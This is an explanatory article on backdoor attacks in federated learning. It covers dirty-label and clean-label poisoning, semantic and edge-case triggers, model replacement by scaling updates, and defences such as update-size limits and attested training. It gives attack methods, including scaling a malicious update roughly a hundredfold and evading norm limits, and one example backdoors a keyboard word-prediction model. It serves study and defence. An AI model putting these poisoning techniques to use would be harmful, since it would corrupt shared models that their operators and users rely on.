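# Dirty-label data poisoning in collaborative training: how malicious participants implant backdoors through labels, triggers and local training

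## Collaborative training and the backdoor problem

In federated learning, many parties train one machine-learning model together without sharing their data. A central server sends copies of the shared model to the participants, which may be phones or whole organisations. Each participant trains its copy on its own data and returns only the resulting changes to the model. The server combines these changes into a new version of the model, and the cycle repeats.

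McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind. A program that guesses the next word on a phone keyboard learns best from what people really type, but that includes passwords and private messages. Federated learning leaves the text on the phone. By 2019, Google was training its Gboard keyboard this way, and Apple was using the method for its own keyboard and for the "Hey Siri" voice feature, as Avent, Kairouz and colleagues reported in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019). In medicine, the total number of patients may be large, but their records sit in many separate health systems that cannot easily pool them, as Boutros (2026) points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*.

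Because the server cannot see the training data, it cannot tell whether somebody has tampered with them. A malicious participant can use this to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the shared model learns in training and shows only on inputs the attacker chooses. The model handles all other inputs normally.

### One round of training

At the start of each round, the server picks some of the available participants at random and sends them the current shared model, called the global model. Phones are usually available only when they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. Each selected participant goes through its own examples, typically a few times, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the model's errors. It then subtracts the weights it received from its new weights and sends back only the difference, called its update.

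Combining the updates is the job of the aggregation rule, in the simplest case an average. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write it like this:

Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ + (η/n) × (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₘ)

Gₜ is the global model in round t, and Gₜ₊₁ is the new one. U₁ to Uₘ are the updates from the m participants that the server drew for this round, and n is the total number of participants, including those not drawn. The server's operator sets the global learning rate, η (eta), to control how far each round moves the model. Models and updates are long lists of weights, so they are added weight by weight.

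Suppose the server draws ten of 100 participants. With η = 10, the fraction η/n is one tenth, so the server adds the average of the ten updates to the global model, which makes the new global model the average of the ten trained models. With η = 1, the value Bagdasaryan and colleagues used for image classification, the fraction is one hundredth, and the global model moves only a tenth of the way towards that average.

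In the original version of the rule, McMahan and colleagues weighted each participant by its number of training examples, so a phone with a thousand pictures had ten times the influence of a phone with a hundred. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, uses equal weights because a malicious participant could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

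Averaging neural networks does not always produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of models to recognise handwritten digits, giving each model its own 600 images. Averaging two models that had started from different random weights produced a bad model, but when the two had started from the same weights, their average had a lower error on the full training set than either model alone. In federated learning, the server provides this common starting point by sending every selected participant the same global model.

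### The participants and their uneven data

Researchers usually distinguish two settings by who takes part. In the cross-device setting, the participants are phones or other consumer devices. Avent and colleagues put typical populations at between a million and ten billion devices, of which the server picks 50 to 5,000 for each round. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, and any one phone will probably take part only once. In the cross-silo setting, the participants are organisations such as hospitals or banks. There may be as few as two, though *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) gives dozens or hundreds as more common, and most join every round. Lyu, Yu and colleagues note in *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2020) that these organisations also tend to have far more computing power and technical skill than phone owners. Avent and colleagues therefore judge that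 a single malicious participant may be insignificant among phones but have an enormous effect among organisations.

In both settings the data are uneven, meaning the mix of classes or styles differs between participants. Papers call such data "non-IID", for "not independent and identically distributed". Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, give the example of hospitals that specialise in different diseases and so hold different diagnoses. Phones in the city and in the countryside hold photos of different scenes. Some devices also hold more data than others.

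Most backdoor experiments are simulations, so the experimenters have to create this unevenness themselves. They split a public dataset unequally, drawing each participant's share from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions. Lowering one parameter makes the shares more unequal. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set this parameter to 0.9 and Dao and colleagues set it to 0.5, so the honest participants' data can vary more in one experiment than in another, even when both use the same pictures.

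Uneven data matters for security because it makes honest updates disagree. A participant with a small, one-sided dataset trains a model that fits its own examples closely and drifts away from the global model. Averaging evens out these drifts, whereas rejecting every unusual update would discard the variety that federated learning exists to capture. According to *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), there is often no observable difference between a malicious participant and an honest one with poor data.

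The server also cannot inspect the training examples, because the raw data and their labels stay with the participants. *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), explains that keeping raw data local reduces the privacy risk. A company that trains a model in its own data centre can have staff compare a picture with its label. On a phone, the labels come from use. McMahan and colleagues observe that in typed text the next word serves as the label, and that a photo app can record which pictures the owner deletes, shares or views. Nobody outside the phone checks these labels against the data. Some systems also hide the individual updates through secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only their sum to the server.

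### Cars, birds and a mark

For example, one hundred participants might train a model to sort pictures into ten classes, including cars and birds. In each round, the server picks ten participants at random. An attacker who controls at least one of the hundred wants the global model to classify cars with a certain mark as birds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on CIFAR-10, a public collection with 50,000 small training pictures. Seven years later, Dao and colleagues again used 100 participants, with ten per round, on that dataset.

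The mark is the trigger, the pattern or feature in an input that activates the backdoor. It could be a patch of pixels that the attacker adds to the digital image, or something in the scene itself, such as a racing stripe on the car. "Bird" is the target label, the output that the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. The attacker places marked cars among a malicious participant's training pictures and labels them "bird". Unmarked cars keep the label "car", so that the model learns to respond to the mark rather than classify every car as a bird. NIST (2025), in its classification of attacks on machine learning, traces the technique to BadNets, a 2017 attack that added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to the target class.

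Two measurements show how well the attack works. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target label. For example, if the target label is "bird" and the model classifies 150 of 200 triggered car images as birds, the attack success rate is 75%.

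The words "not already of the target class" matter when the trigger can go on any picture. In one experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker wanted the model to classify every image with a certain pixel pattern as a bird. An attack that relied on poisoned data alone failed completely, but its measured success rate was 10% because a tenth of the pictures were birds. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), a paper on detecting and containing backdoors, excludes pictures already of the target class from the count. Even then, the rate can be slightly above zero without any attack, since a clean model will sometimes mistake a car for a bird. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the same figure for a clean model.

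### A backdoor is not sabotage

An attacker with a cruder aim could try to ruin the global model. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and papers on federated learning often call it an untargeted or Byzantine attack ("Byzantine" describes participants that may behave in any way). In the running example, a saboteur might label all its pictures at random, or send back meaningless numbers, until the model could no longer tell cats from trucks. The operator would probably notice, because ordinary performance metrics usually reveal such an attack, according to NIST. NIST also says that in federated learning the attacker usually needs a large percentage of the participants to carry it out.

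A backdoor can leave those metrics almost unchanged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried green cars as one trigger, and counted 30 of them in CIFAR-10. If a model got all 30 wrong and nothing else changed, its accuracy on 50,000 pictures would fall by 0.06 percentage points. If the trigger is a mark that appears only on the attacker's pictures, accuracy need not fall at all.

Avent and colleagues describe a continuum between sabotage and backdoor attacks. An attack that spoils the model for everyone except a small group begins to resemble a targeted one, and a backdoor whose trigger happens to be present in every test picture amounts to sabotage. But a saboteur wants main-task accuracy to drop, while a backdoor attacker needs both main-task accuracy and the attack success rate to stay high, preferably for many rounds after the last malicious update.

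### Full control of a small part

NIST notes that poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The documented cases it lists are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took down in 2016 after less than a day of contact with Twitter users; a campaign of millions of emails aimed at Gmail's spam filter; and a batch of altered ransomware samples that misled the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. None of these systems was federated, but they all kept learning from whatever outsiders sent in, as federated learning does by design.

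Collaborative training also gives an attacker control of the whole training process for one or a few participants, but not of the other participants or the server. An attacker who has taken over a phone, say with malware in its learning software, chooses the examples, the labels, the way the phone trains and the update it sends. The other participants train honestly on data that the attacker does not control, and the server picks participants and combines updates by its own rule. Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not even know that rule. By contrast, attackers in older poisoning research typically supplied a significant fraction of all the training data, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out.

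Averaging can leave a single malicious participant with little influence on the global model. Suppose that one weight in the global model is 0.50 and the backdoor needs it to be 0.80. The malicious participant returns 0.80, an update of +0.30. The nine honest participants in the round each return 0.52, an update of +0.02. The ten updates add up to 0.48, which moves the weight to 0.548 with η = 10 and to only about 0.505 with η = 1. In later rounds, honest participants pull the weight back towards the value that suits their own data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed this when the attacker trained on backdoored inputs and submitted the resulting model unchanged. Averaging cancelled most of the attacker's contribution, and the backdoor soon disappeared from the global model.

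The attacker also cannot choose which rounds to join. In the running example, the server has a one-in-ten chance of selecting a given participant in any round, so a lone malicious participant would almost certainly be selected at least once in 50 rounds (the chance of missing all of them is about 0.5%). With 100 million phones and 5,000 selected in each round, the chance per round is one in 20,000. An attacker can respond by controlling more participants or by increasing the effect of each update, for example by enlarging it before sending it. The attacker can also wait, because training may continue for as long as the model is in use, and each round is another chance to be selected.

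## What makes a label dirty

A malicious participant can give its training examples any labels it likes, because nobody else sees its data. Dirty-label poisoning means giving some of those examples labels that do not match their content, such as "bird" for a photo of a car or "1" for a handwritten 7. In a dirty-label backdoor attack, the attacker gives the target label to examples that contain the trigger but belong to other classes.

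### The training loss

A neural network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the labels. In classification, the loss on one picture is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the picture's label. If the model gives "car" a probability of 90% for a picture labelled "car", the loss is about 0.1. If it gives "bird" a probability of only 1% for a marked car labelled "bird", the loss is about 4.6.

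Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over all the training examples. When a malicious participant trains on a mix of clean and poisoned examples, that average has two parts:

L(w) = (1/N) × [ Σ(clean) ℓ(w; x, y) + Σ(poisoned) ℓ(w; T(x), y\*) ]

Here w stands for the model's weights, N for the number of examples, and ℓ for the loss on a single example. A clean example is a picture x with its true label y. A poisoned example is a picture with the trigger added, T(x), paired with the target label y\*. The poison rate is the share of the N examples that are poisoned.

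An honest participant minimises only the clean part of the loss, which keeps the model accurate on ordinary pictures. The poisoned part falls only when the model assigns the target label to pictures that contain the trigger. The attacker can use the usual training procedure, which reduces both parts at once.

### Why the false label matters

Without the false label, the model may hardly learn the trigger. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) added a trigger only to pictures that already belonged to the target class, so every label stayed correct. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack success rate rose above 50% for only one target class. They argue that the model can classify these pictures by their ordinary features, so it learns little association between the trigger and the label.

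A false label makes a picture's ordinary features poor predictors of its label. Suppose the attacker marks pictures of cars, ships and horses and labels them all "bird". Wheels and hooves do not predict "bird", because many other pictures show them under the correct labels. The mark is the only feature that all the poisoned pictures share and the clean ones lack. A network could still memorise each poisoned picture separately, but the mark is easier to learn. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, describe it as a shortcut. Turner and colleagues also note that training gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong, which at first include a marked car labelled "bird".

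This only works if the participant also trains on correctly labelled examples, such as the unmarked cars labelled "car". If every picture had the label "bird", the model could reach a very low loss by predicting "bird" every time. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put 20 backdoor images in each batch of 64 (the examples the model processes before each adjustment of its weights), a poison rate of about 31%. For a pixel pattern that should work on any picture, they used five per batch, or 8%, and the attacker needed 20,000 clean images. With fewer, the model classified most inputs as birds. Since 20,000 images are two fifths of the CIFAR-10 training set, an ordinary participant in a group of one hundred would not have nearly enough.

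The best mix of poisoned and clean data depends on the attack. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) varied this mix for a backdoor built from rare pictures. The attack was weak when the malicious participant's data contained too few of these pictures or nothing else.

### Clean labels and flipped labels

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the inputs but every label stays correct. The usual approach, as in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), is to add the trigger only to pictures from the target class, in the hope that the model will associate the trigger with that class. For example, the attacker marks pictures of birds, leaves them labelled "bird", and later puts the same mark on a picture of a car to try to make the model classify it as a bird.

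Turner and colleagues got this to work by making the marked birds harder for a model to recognise. In one version, they used an image-generating network to blend each bird slightly towards another class. In another, they made small pixel changes that raised the loss of a separately trained classifier. People still saw a bird, but the mark was now easier for the model to learn than the bird's own features.

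Label flipping needs no trigger. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who changes the label of every example in one class to another class, leaves the pictures alone, trains as usual and sends the update. Over several rounds, the global model begins to confuse the two classes, which damages the main task. In one experiment in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the false label was "truck". When 10% of the participants were malicious, the model's score on the victim class fell from 88.1% to 50.3%, while its score on the other classes stayed at about 73%.

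Wei and colleagues write each attack as a change to an example (x, y), with a prime for whatever the attacker alters:

| Attack | Change to the example | In the running example | What the model later gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | (x, y) → (x, y′) | Ordinary car labelled "bird" | Ordinary cars |
| Dirty-label backdoor | (x, y) → (x′, y′) | Marked car labelled "bird" | Pictures with the mark |
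| Clean-label backdoor | (x, y) → (x′, y) | Marked bird labelled "bird" | Pictures with the mark |

Papers use the terms "dirty-label" and "label flipping" inconsistently. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) gives label flipping as one example of dirty-label poisoning. Sameera and colleagues instead list clean-label and dirty-label attacks as two variants of label flipping, even though their clean-label attacker cannot change any labels. Lyu and colleagues use "clean-label" and "dirty-label" for kinds of backdoor attack. Wei and colleagues count backdoors as dirty-label poisoning in their threat model, but use "targeted dirty-label poisoning" only for label flipping in their formulas. *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (2023) uses the term "poisoned label attacks".

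The word "backdoor" is no more reliable. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues use it for an attack in which two fake participants made a model misclassify 96.2% of handwritten 1s as 7s. The 1s were ordinary images with no trigger, so "label flipping" describes the attack better. Checking what the attacker did to the image and the label is safer than relying on the name.

### Green cars and unusual planes

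In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a feature already in the scene, so the attacker skips the usual dirty-label step of adding a trigger to the picture and changes only the label. Bagdasaryan and colleagues labelled CIFAR-10 photos of green cars as "bird", and did the same with cars that had racing stripes and cars parked in front of walls with vertical stripes.

These labels are dirty because a green car is still a car. Each example changes from (x, y) to (x, y′), as in label flipping, and the two attacks differ only in which examples the attacker relabels. Relabelling every car is label flipping, while relabelling only the green ones and keeping other cars labelled "car" creates a backdoor. A single relabelled example is not enough to distinguish the two attacks.

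Semantic backdoors can be more convenient for an attacker, since anyone who photographs a green car will set off a backdoor that uses green cars as its trigger. But there may be few images to train them on. CIFAR-10 has only 30 images of green cars, and the attacker trained on 27 of them, with random noise added to help the model generalise. The experimenters tested the backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the other three, so the test covered very few cars.

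Bagdasaryan and colleagues also arranged the data so that no honest participant had a green car. When honest participants hold similar pictures with correct labels, the attack can still succeed, but the backdoor fades faster. The striped walls worked better than the green cars, and the researchers suspect this was because green cars look more like the honest participants' data.

Wang and colleagues extended that idea in 2020 with edge-case backdoors, which use inputs that are rare in the data as a whole. They collected photos of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not appear in CIFAR-10, and labelled them "truck". For a model that reads handwritten digits, they took 7s from Swedish church records of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and labelled them "1".

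An input x belongs to an edge-case set if its probability under the data distribution is at most p, where p is small but above zero. Wang and colleagues excluded inputs with a probability of zero because these are easier to detect. To estimate how rare an input is, an attacker can run ordinary examples through a trained network, fit a statistical model to the values in the network's second-to-last layer, and check how probable the new input's values are under that model. By this measure, the Swedish digits were far less probable than those in MNIST, a standard digit collection.

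Earlier researchers had found that poisoned data alone did little against federated learning. Wang and colleagues showed that it could work if the inputs were rare enough. Their attacks, some of which changed only the training data, succeeded on image and text tasks when 0.5% to 1% of participants were malicious. They then gave honest participants some of the rare inputs with correct labels. On all five tasks, the attack weakened as honest participants held a larger share of these inputs, but it was still fairly strong when they held half.

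Whether an example is rare is separate from whether its label is dirty. The definition of an edge-case set places no condition on the labels, so an image of a Southwest plane is an edge case whether it is labelled "airplane" or "truck", though only the "truck" label is dirty. Rarity helps the attacker because few honest participants have correctly labelled examples that would counteract the dirty label.

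### When people disagree about the true label

All these definitions assume that each example has one true label. Wei and colleagues require the attacker's label to differ from it, and Turner and colleagues call an example label-consistent if it looks correctly labelled to a human. The true label is clear enough for pictures of cars and birds, but two radiologists may disagree about a scan, and a 7 in unfamiliar handwriting can look like a 1.

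The boundary between a clean and a dirty label can be gradual, as Turner and colleagues' pictures show. They blended a frog into a horse in small steps, and they could take a picture from slightly altered to visibly mislabelled by strengthening their pixel changes. People would disagree about the labels of some pictures in between. Such pictures are also useful to an attacker, because a model that cannot easily classify a picture by its content is more likely to rely on the trigger.

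Suppose doctors are evenly split between "benign" and "malignant" on each of 100 scans held by a malicious hospital. The hospital adds a mark to 50 of them, labels those "benign", and labels the rest "malignant". A doctor could defend each label, yet across the set the mark predicts the label perfectly. Checking the scans one at a time would not reveal this pattern.

One way to extend the definition is to call a label dirty if the attacker would have chosen a different one without the trigger. A marked bird has a clean label because the attacker would have labelled it "bird" anyway. The attacker would have labelled a green car "car" if it were any other colour, so its label is dirty. The hospital's "benign" labels are also dirty, since it chose them because of the mark. However, only the attacker knows the reason for each label, so an auditor would have to look for a suspicious pattern across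 many examples.

### Does an attacker gain anything from clean labels?

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, studied dirty labels because they thought the usual reason for clean ones did not apply. Clean-label attacks assume that some process certifies the labels, and federated learning has no such process. Spelled out, the argument is:

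1. Clean labels help an attacker only if somebody compares the labels with the data.
2. In federated learning, nobody outside the participant does.
3. Clean labels make a backdoor harder to implant.

An attacker who kept the labels clean would therefore pay a price and get nothing for it.

Inspection can expose false labels. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images, then scored all of them with a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted images. Among the roughly 300 images with the highest loss, they found about 20 of the poisoned ones. A random sample of that size would contain fewer than one on average. But this inspection requires access to the images and their labels, which only the participant has in federated learning. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues write that dirty-label poisoning is generally easier to detect because the mismatches are more apparent, and they suggest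 local checks that remove highly implausible labels. A malicious participant that controls its own software could switch such a check off.

It is less certain that clean labels help only against label inspection. The server may not have access to the labels, but it often receives the updates, and Wei and colleagues found that poisoned examples tended to produce larger updates than honest data did. If clean-label poisoning produced less conspicuous updates, it would have some value even where nobody inspects the labels. Wei and colleagues' measurements do not show whether it does, because they compare poisoned updates with honest ones rather than dirty-label updates with clean-label ones.

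Clean labels have also become less of a disadvantage for attackers since 2018. Yang and colleagues use a faint checkerboard of lighter and darker pixels, which stands out statistically because neighbouring pixels in natural photos are usually similar. They added it to 20 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 255, and reached an attack success rate of 95.72%. However, this was ordinary centralised training, with no honest participants to dilute the effect. If clean labels bring an attacker no benefit, even a small remaining disadvantage is a reason to avoid them.

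Bhagoji and colleagues gave another reason, which no longer holds up well. They wrote that clean-label attacks need access to the global model's weights during training, and that an attacker in federated learning lacks this access. A selected participant receives the global model at the start of the round, though it cannot know what the model will be after the server combines the updates. The checkerboard attack does not need a model at all.

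False labels alone may not be enough for an attack to succeed. Bhagoji and colleagues tried to make the global model misclassify a single picture of a clothing item. In centralised training, about 50 poisoned examples can achieve this kind of result. They gave one malicious participant 1,000 mislabelled copies of the picture, with ten participants in each round, but the attack failed completely because averaging shrank the malicious participant's update. The attack succeeded only when that participant enlarged its update before sending it.

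### When somebody else controls the labels

In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different information about the same people. A bank might know which customers repaid their loans, while a shop knows what those customers bought. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou et al., 2026) reports that WeBank uses this method to assess the risk of loans to small businesses. One participant, the active party, holds all the labels. The others, the passive parties, each turn their data into a list of numbers called an embedding and send it to the active party. The active party then makes the prediction and compares it with the true label.

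A malicious passive party has no labels to falsify. To connect a trigger with the target label, it has to add the trigger to records that already have that label, but it does not know which records those are. Targeted attacks in this setting therefore usually begin by inferring the labels. Liu and colleagues do this with a few labelled examples from elsewhere. Embeddings of records with the same label tend to form clusters, and the attacker uses the examples to match each cluster to a label. If the attacker then adds the trigger to the right records, the result is clean-label poisoning, since the attacker cannot change the labels.

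Liu and colleagues found that a passive party can also attack without a trigger. It must still supply embeddings when the model is in use, so it can train honestly and later send a false embedding that leads to the target label. On five datasets, this attack performed two to 50 times as well as three earlier backdoor attacks. Withholding labels from passive parties prevents them from carrying out dirty-label poisoning, but they can still manipulate the predictions. Withholding labels also does not stop a malicious active party, which could mislabel every record.

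Using outside annotators doesn't prevent dirty-label poisoning if the attacker controls local training. Suppose a hospital sends its scans to an independent radiologist for labelling. An attacker who controls the hospital's training software can change the labels after they come back. If the attacker can only tamper with the scans before they leave the hospital, they can add a trigger but must accept the radiologist's labels.

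Audits have a similar weakness, because a malicious participant can show the auditor a clean copy of the data and train on a poisoned one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that existing systems do not verify that participants have trained correctly. An audit constrains the attacker only if the auditor can confirm that the participant trained on the same data and labels that the auditor checked. In that case, at the 31% poison rate that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, an auditor who checked ten random training examples would have about a 98% chance of seeing at least one false label. Clean labels would then be worth their drawbacks to the attacker, because a marked bird labelled "bird" would pass a check of its label.

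## Control over data, training and the update

Checking a participant's data and labels does not constrain how the participant trains or what it sends to the server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues list four capabilities of an attacker who has taken over a participant. The attacker controls the participant's training data. The attacker also controls its training procedure, including the number of epochs (passes through the data) and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). Finally, the attacker can change the trained model's weights before submitting it and can adapt the attack from round to round.

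Not every attacker has all four. Published attacks mostly assume one of three levels of control:

| Level of control | What the attacker can change | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | Inputs, triggers and labels | Data poisoning |
| Data and training | Also the epochs, learning rate and loss | Model poisoning |
| Data, training and update | Also the weights that the participant sends | Model poisoning |

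An attacker can adapt from round to round at every level of control. Even one who controls only the data can put a new trigger on the images before the next round.

### What control over training adds

An attacker who controls only the data has to accept whatever update the normal training software produces. Control over training allows a more precise attack. In one experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker wanted a keyboard to suggest "delicious" after the words "pasta from Astoria is". Honest participants computed the loss on every word of their text, but the attacker computed it only on the last word of the chosen sentence. The attacker's model therefore learned the suggestion and otherwise stayed close to the global model.

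The order of the training examples can matter too. In *Curse or Redemption?*, Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021) found that backdoors were weaker and less predictable when participants' data were uneven, even when half of the participants in each round were malicious. But attackers could make up for this by saving the poisoned examples for the end of local training instead of spreading them evenly, presumably because less clean training then followed to weaken the trigger's effect. An attacker who controls only the data can't do this if the training software shuffles the examples.

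An attacker can also add a term to the loss that penalises updates the server might flag as anomalous, though this usually weakens the backdoor somewhat.

### Why averaging dilutes the attack

Averaging shrinks the attacker's update, however well the attacker trains. With η = 1 and n = 100, the update moves the global model only 1% of the way towards the attacker's backdoored model.

If the honest participants changed nothing and the attacker aimed for the same backdoored model every time, the attacker would need to take part in 69 rounds to move the global model halfway there. Since the server selects a given participant in one round out of ten, this would take about 690 rounds of training. A network's output does not change in proportion to its weights, so the backdoor could appear earlier or later than the halfway point. In practice, honest participants also keep pulling the weights back.

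The attacker could try to make up for the dilution through training alone. Bhagoji and colleagues included the server's scaling in the attacker's training objective, so that training would have to produce a large enough update. They found it much more effective to train normally and then multiply the finished update. Multiplying the update requires control over what the participant sends.

### Model replacement

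Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked out how large the multiplier should be. Suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model, X, and wants it to become the next global model. The attacker's update is Uₘ, and the other m − 1 updates are honest. Putting X in place of Gₜ₊₁ in the averaging rule gives:

X = Gₜ + (η/n) × (U₁ + … + Uₘ₋₁ + Uₘ)

Solving this for the attacker's update gives:

Uₘ = (n/η) × (X − Gₜ) − (U₁ + … + Uₘ₋₁)

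The attacker knows X and Gₜ but cannot see the honest updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that these nearly cancel out once the global model is close to convergence, the point at which further training barely improves it. By then the model has learned what the participants' data have in common, and each honest update mostly reflects the peculiarities of one participant's data. If the honest updates add up to roughly zero, the last term disappears:

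Uₘ ≈ (n/η) × (X − Gₜ)

Without scaling, the attacker would send the update X − Gₜ. In model replacement with η = 1 and n = 100, the attacker multiplies this update by 100, which exactly offsets the server's division by 100.

In the earlier example, a weight is 0.50 in the global model and the backdoor requires it to be 0.80. The malicious participant now sends +30 instead of +0.30, while the nine honest participants still send +0.02 each. The updates add up to 30.18, and adding a hundredth of that to the weight brings it to 0.8018. The extra 0.0018 comes from the honest participants, whose updates would have moved the weight by the same amount without an attack.

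If the attacker sends the approximate update, the next global model is the attacker's backdoored model X plus the usual contribution of the honest participants. This contribution is small late in training but large early on, because all participants are then teaching the model the same common patterns, such as frequent words, and their updates point in similar directions. These early updates can overwrite the weights that hold the backdoor. In a word-prediction experiment that ran for 10,000 rounds, backdoors inserted in the very early rounds soon disappeared, whereas those inserted after round 1,000 tended to last.

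Bhagoji and colleagues go further and call model replacement ineffective before convergence. Their own attack enlarged only the part of the update that came from the mislabelled examples. With ten participants, all taking part in every round, the global model was highly confident in the attacker's chosen answer after three rounds.

The attacker may also not know n or η. Wang and colleagues write that model replacement requires near-perfect knowledge of such numbers. Experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that less precise knowledge can be enough, since multipliers well below n/η produced high backdoor accuracy even though they did not fully replace the global model.

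### Eight participants against 400

Data poisoning needed far more malicious participants than model replacement in a word-prediction experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. They treated about 80,000 Reddit users as participants, selected 100 in each round, and averaged the backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds. With model replacement, eight malicious participants were enough for an average of 50%. The paper's introduction gives the number needed for data poisoning as 400, but its results section gives 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,000. Data poisoning therefore needed either 50 or 250 times as many malicious participants, depending on which figure is correct.

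On CIFAR-10, an attacker controlling 1% of the participants did as well with model replacement as one controlling 20% did with data poisoning. Model replacement also implanted the pixel-pattern backdoor, whose accuracy had stayed at chance level with data poisoning alone. When the server selected a single malicious participant in a single round, model replacement raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100%, while data poisoning had no effect.

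These figures mainly show the value of controlling the update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call their baseline data poisoning, but they say the attacker may also change the learning rate and the number of epochs. The baseline attacker clearly did not multiply the update at the end. The server in these comparisons also accepted updates of any size, including one scaled up to 100 times its original size.

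### Limiting the size of updates

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested an obvious countermeasure, which is to limit how large an update can be. The size, or norm, of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared weight changes. If it exceeds a limit M, the server shrinks the whole update until its size is M:

U → U / max(1, ‖U‖/M)

Smaller updates stay as they are. The direction of an update also stays the same, so a malicious participant can still move the model towards the backdoor, but not with an update 100 times as large as everyone else's.

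Sun and colleagues used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, about 100 images each, and treated each person as a participant. The server selected 30 participants in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by certain people as 1s, so the trigger was a style of handwriting. In most tests, the attacker used the 7s of 30 writers, around 300 images. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, they let honest participants hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits.

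Without any limit, the attack depended heavily on the number of malicious participants. The researchers compared malicious shares of 3.3% (one attacker in every round) and 0.33% (one attacker in every tenth round), and concluded that the attack becomes less effective when the share falls below 1%.

They then tried limits of 3, 5 and 10 with one attacker in every round. The attacker knew the limit and trained so that the enlarged update would stay just within it. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were smaller than 2, so a limit of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged. That limit stopped the attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. With 30 participants per round, the attacker could contribute at most a thirtieth of 3, or 0.1, to the average. A limit of 5 was not enough by itself, but adding a little random noise to the model weakened the attack further.

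A suitable limit therefore removes most of what an attacker gains by controlling the update, but it is less clear how often a suitable limit exists. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also tried limits, for word prediction with 1,000 participants per round. Their attack still worked for some sentences when 5% of the participants in the round were malicious, and limits low enough to stop it also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. A limit can stop the backdoor without much loss of accuracy only if honest updates are clearly smaller than the update the backdoor needs. This was true for the handwritten digits, but apparently not for the Reddit posts. Sun and colleagues do not offer a rule for choosing the limit, and they say an attacker might find a better strategy than the one they tested.

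Secure aggregation also makes a limit on updates hard to enforce, because the server cannot measure individual updates and a malicious participant would not limit its own. Cryptographic range proofs could let participants show that an update is within the limit without revealing the update. In 2019, researchers were still looking for an efficient way to do this.

A size limit is much less effective against an attacker who doesn't rely on enlarged updates. A year later, Wang and colleagues found that their data-only attack with rare pictures still worked under such a limit, even when the attacker took part in only one of every ten rounds. They suggest that the attacker can insert the backdoor gradually over these rounds.

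### When hardware protects the training

Researchers became interested in data-only attacks again because of size limits and protected hardware. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that isolates the code it runs from the device's other software. Through remote attestation, the device can send the server a signed report of the code it has loaded. If every participant must train inside such an environment, an attacker can no longer change the loss or multiply the update.

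*Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning* (Zhang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) assumes that every participant, including a malicious one, trains correctly and sends the true result. The attacker can change only the training data, but can read the global model in every round because the participant may need it outside the protected area to make predictions. The attack uses this access to compute a new trigger from each global model.

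Zhang, Gong and Reiter also argue that data poisoning is easier to carry out and harder to prevent, because participants may collect their data from places anyone can reach. For example, self-driving cars learn from road signs, and anyone can put a sticker on a sign. However, a sticker supplies only the trigger, and a dirty-label attack also needs a false label.

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a system of this kind for small devices. Training runs outside the protected area, while a recorder inside that area logs the program's steps and its use of important values such as the weights, the loss and the training data. The device signs this log together with the update and a number that the server issues for that round, so nobody can reuse an old report. The server discards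 the update if the log does not match correct training.

Under plain averaging, two backdoor attacks that interfered with training while it was running had success rates between 8.4% and 70.5%, depending on the attack and the data. With Sentinel, the success rate was 0% in every case. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, Sentinel increased training time by about 9% to 20% and memory use by less than 1%.

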